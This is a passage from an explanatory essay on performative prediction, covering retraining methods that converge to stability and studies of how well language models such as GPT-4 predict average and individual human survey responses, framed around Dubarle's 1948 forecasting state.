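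More recent work has found ways to reach stability when simple retraining fails. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest, and prove that this converges for a broader class of problems. In the election example, a simple version is for the pollster to announce the average of the last two results instead of the latest one. The swings then slowly die down, even when each announced point of lead reduces the actual lead by 1.5 points. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes other variants, including some for cases in which the modeller is uncertain about the data. It also warns that some methods may favour models under which the data vary less, which can increase bias.

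The framework also needs less knowledge of people than von Neumann's games. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that it makes assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond to the model, but does not model what they want. A ministry would not need to know why shoppers hoard, only that a slightly different price produces slightly different queues. But a black market may appear suddenly, which would violate the smoothness assumption. The usual theory also takes *D* to be fixed, so that the same settings always produce the same data, whereas a pollster has one election every four years, and by the third the voters have changed. Retraining therefore suits navigation apps and lenders, who get new data every day, better than it suits Dubarle's state. The inquiry of 1948 could not tell changes caused by forecasts from changes with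 other causes. This is still a research problem, which *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* addresses.

### Predicting how people will respond on average

A government would need a model of average human psychology, which Dubarle took for granted, before it could worry about reactions to its forecasts. Language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, now supply a rough version. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with more than 105,000 participants in all, and asked GPT-4 to answer as the participants would. Its predictions of the 476 measured effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For unpublished experiments, which the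 model could not have read about, the correlation was 0.90.

Models did worse in tests from 2025, partly because the tests were more demanding. In *SimBench*, Tiancheng Hu and colleagues compared models with people on 20 datasets and scored how well each model reproduced the whole spread of human answers, with 100 for a perfect match. The best model scored about 41. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions where people differ. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues gave a model detailed information about particular people and tried to make it imitate each of them. Over 19 studies, the correlation between a person's answers and the model's was only about 0.2.

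Dubarle asked only for averages, so the weak results for individuals would not have troubled him. The poor scores on the spread of opinion are more serious, because two populations with the same average can react very differently to a price cap if one contains a few people ready to start a black market. The researchers used models from 2025 or earlier, and larger models did better in *SimBench*, so the stronger models of 2026 would probably score higher.

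However, these tests don't show whether forecasts stay accurate once people react to them. The participants answered without seeing the model's forecast, so the correlation of 0.85 measures the accuracy of an unpublished forecast. To learn whether that accuracy would hold after publication, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants what the model predicts people like them will choose, then compare the two halves' answers. They would also have to repeat this with the same people over several years, since Dubarle's strongest point was that people's reactions to forecasts change.
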